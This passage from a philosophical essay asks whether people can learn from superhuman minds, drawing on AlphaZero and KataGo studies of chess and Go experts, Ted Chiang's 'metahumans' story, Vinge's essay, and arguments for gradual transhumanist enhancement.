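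Four grandmasters are too few to settle much, and the experiment had no comparison group who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues mention that the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The second step also limits what the experiment can show, because it removed any concept that a weaker machine could not learn. Many of those concepts were probably useless, but some may have been too difficult to teach.

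It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. Schut and colleagues found it hard to name the concepts without oversimplifying them, and admit that two puzzles for the same concept may not obviously have anything in common. The players may have learned to recognise good moves without being able to explain why they were good, as native speakers can follow a rule of grammar without being able to state it. This is more than relying on testimony, because the players could find new moves themselves, but it falls short of the kind of explanation Thurston wanted.

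### Go after AlphaGo

A study of Go suggests that a whole profession can learn from machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, a superhuman program, to score more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. If the program's choice gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's choice gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

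Scores for the quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and 2017, when more such programs appeared. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games earlier in the game. The quality of the moves that first departed rose by about 1.1 points, and that of other moves by about 0.6. Those gains are small for a single move, but they add up because each player makes 30 of the 60 moves that the study examined in each game.

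The players probably learned something more general from the programs than a list of good moves. To test whether they had simply memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues set aside the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found a similar improvement in the rest. Play also improved after the 20th move, by which point 99 per cent of games no longer matched any recorded sequence, and in replies to opponents who had just made a move the program would not have chosen.

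There is no comparison group of professionals without AI, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the improvement. A program also rated the moves, so moves typical of programs would score well. The players were still weaker than the programs they learned from.

Both studies tested experts on a game that people invented, in which anyone can find out who won. An amateur would probably have learned less from AlphaZero's puzzles than a world champion did, and there is no comparable way to test a new theory of free will. The studies support a modest hope that when a machine gets ahead in a subject people already know well, the best experts can learn some of what it has found. Everyone else would then rely on those experts, as they already do in physics.

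### When the greater minds are human

In a short story in *Nature*, Chiang (2000) imagines a world where human scientists have published nothing original for 25 years. "Metahumans" do the most advanced research and share their findings directly from brain to brain. Human journals print translations of these findings that puzzle even the most brilliant readers. Some scientists have given up. Others interpret the translations, take metahuman devices apart to find out how they work, or try to detect from a distance what a metahuman laboratory beneath the Gobi Desert is doing.

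The metahumans in Chiang's story are people's own children, though it could easily be a story about AI. Their abilities come from a gene therapy that doctors must give before an embryo's brain begins to form. Parents can let such a child join metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or keep the child out of it, which is severe deprivation for a metahuman. Almost no parents choose the therapy any more. The story isn't evidence that this would happen, but it is consistent, and it shows that a mind could come from human parents and still be as hard for them to understand as a machine.

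Transhumanists can obscure this problem with the word "we". Torres used it to include our posthuman descendants, so the claim that we might one day explain consciousness could come true without anyone now alive understanding the explanation. By the same reasoning, australopithecines could be said to have discovered quantum mechanics because their descendants did, even though no australopithecine understood it.

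Enhancing adults would avoid the problem only if the person who wanted the answer were still the same person when she received it, and Vernor Vinge doubted that she would be. His 1993 essay argued that a mind living for an extremely long time would have to grow, because otherwise it would eventually repeat itself like a loop of tape. The later mind would be everything the earlier one was and vastly more, but Vinge asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the mind it started from. We still say that an adult learned to read, although she is much more than the child she used to be. That comparison is less reassuring when the change is so large that everything the person once cared about has become a tiny part of her mind.

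If only a few enhanced people understood consciousness, everyone else would have to take their word for it. That would greatly weaken the transhumanist's argument that knowledge would stay with us, but not defeat it. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine understands anything, but an enhanced person almost certainly would, so at least somebody would understand the explanation. She would also have grown up among ordinary people and might know what they wanted explained. Chiang's narrator is less hopeful, suspecting that the metahumans' advantages make them unaware of human concerns.

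### Gradual change open to everyone

Transhumanists can reply that the gap would be dangerous only if a few people crossed it at once. If enhancement came in small steps and everyone could take them, people slightly ahead could always explain things to those slightly behind. Chiang's narrator hopes for a therapy that would let people upgrade their minds little by little until they matched the metahumans. Thurston noticed that mathematicians who know several fields often act as bridges between specialists who cannot follow one another, and people at intermediate stages of enhancement could do the same. Gradual enhancement would also keep an advantage over AI that a human origin alone does not guarantee, because anyone unwilling to rely on testimony could take the next step and see for herself.

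Explanations might lose something at each stage. If every group passed on 90 per cent of what it understood, only about 35 per cent would remain after ten stages. People at the bottom could still ask those just above them whether the next group up seemed honest and sensible, which is better than trusting a stranger.

The plan requires a kind of enhancement that does not yet exist. Embryo selection cannot help people who are already born, drugs do little, and no implant has made a healthy person think better. The plan also requires the most enhanced people to wait for others or help them keep up. They might instead use their abilities to enhance themselves further, which would widen the gap between them and everyone else. People who refused enhancement, as Nick Bostrom thinks they should be free to do, would end up like Chiang's scientists however gradually everyone else was enhanced.

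Someone who became a vastly greater mind in a hundred stages would end up as far from her original self as someone who did it in one, so Vinge's question would still apply to her. But at each stage she could remember what had puzzled her at the previous one and decide whether to go on. If she still cared about consciousness once she could understand it, she would have the explanation she set out to find.
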